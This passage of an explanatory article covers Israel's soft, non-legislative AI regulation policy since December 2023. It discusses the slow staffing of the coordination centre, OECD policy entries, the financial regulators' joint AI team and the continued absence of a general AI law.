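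The government stayed with soft regulation partly because it has difficulty passing innovative legislation quickly, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute. The institute cited the reform of the privacy law, which had been under way in pieces since 2011. The Knesset passed a major privacy amendment in August 2024, thirteen years after the reform began. If the institute is right, better arguments from the respondents might not have made much difference to the decision on a general law.

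### What has happened since

When the Israel Tech Policy Institute wrote its primer, some time after 22 December 2023, the government had not yet made the decision that Akunis promised. A policy that only the innovation minister has adopted is easier for regulators to set aside, because many of them answer to other ministers or, like the banking supervisor at the central bank, are largely independent.

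The centre also started slowly. On 22 December 2023 the government allowed a senior head of an AI division to be appointed without the usual civil service tender. The institute took the exemption as a sign of the post's importance, but warned that the appointment could be political. When the institute wrote, nobody had advertised the post, staffing of the centre had barely begun, and the government had not allocated the money for it.

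The record after that is incomplete. The State Comptroller had called the national AI programme a dead letter, but an official status report from April 2025, associated with Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, shows that it had not disappeared. Knesset researchers also recorded that some critics thought the programme's limited scope kept Israel from gaining the kind of influence it has in cybersecurity, where the state had acted early and concentrated its efforts.

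The OECD keeps a database of national AI policies. OECD's *עקרונות, מדיניות, רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית 2023*, its entry for the final policy, appears alongside several other Israeli steps, without dates:

- a guide for regulators on using sandboxes;
- an expert forum to help the government write a strategy for the safe use of AI;
- a public call for AI projects in government, which selects them partly on how they manage ethical risks.

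The first two resemble tasks that the ministry had set for the coordination centre, but the OECD does not credit the centre with either. The Prime Minister's Office drew up the national AI plan that the government approved in June 2026, so the innovation ministry may no longer lead on AI. It is unclear whether the centre is operating as the policy intended, and under which ministry.

Financial regulators have done the most visible work on AI in their own field. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *AI In FinTech Team* (October 2023), they had begun to examine the subject over the previous year. They were concerned about information security, biased decisions, consumer protection and competition, and decided to coordinate their positions because these problems affected banking, insurance and securities alike. The team's report, available from the Bank of Israel, lists as members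 the justice and finance ministries, the Banking Supervisor, the Capital Market, Insurance and Savings Authority, the Securities Authority and the Competition Authority. They started from the view that the state needed to make a special effort to study AI in finance and prepare for it.

This is close to what every regulator should do under the final policy, and the members linked their work to Decision 173. But the team was already working two months before Akunis endorsed the policy, and the Ministry of Justice had received its study of AI in financial services in 2022, so the policy may have encouraged the financial regulators' work but did not start it. The Health Ministry had also acted early, with the guidelines on medical AI that the Israel Democracy Institute criticised in January 2023. It is unclear how many other regulators have surveyed the uses of AI in their fields, although the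 policy called for immediate action.

Israel had no general AI law when the policy came out, and IAPP said the government had chosen to do without one "for the time being". In August 2024, Zaltsman and colleagues wrote that Israeli law had no single definition of AI and referred to the December 2023 policy instead. It is unclear whether anyone has put a general AI bill before the Knesset since then, or whether the government has ever carried out the periodic review. The Israel Tech Policy Institute thought the soft framework was workable in a time of rapid change but unsuitable for the long term, and urged Israel to move towards legislation as other leading economies did.
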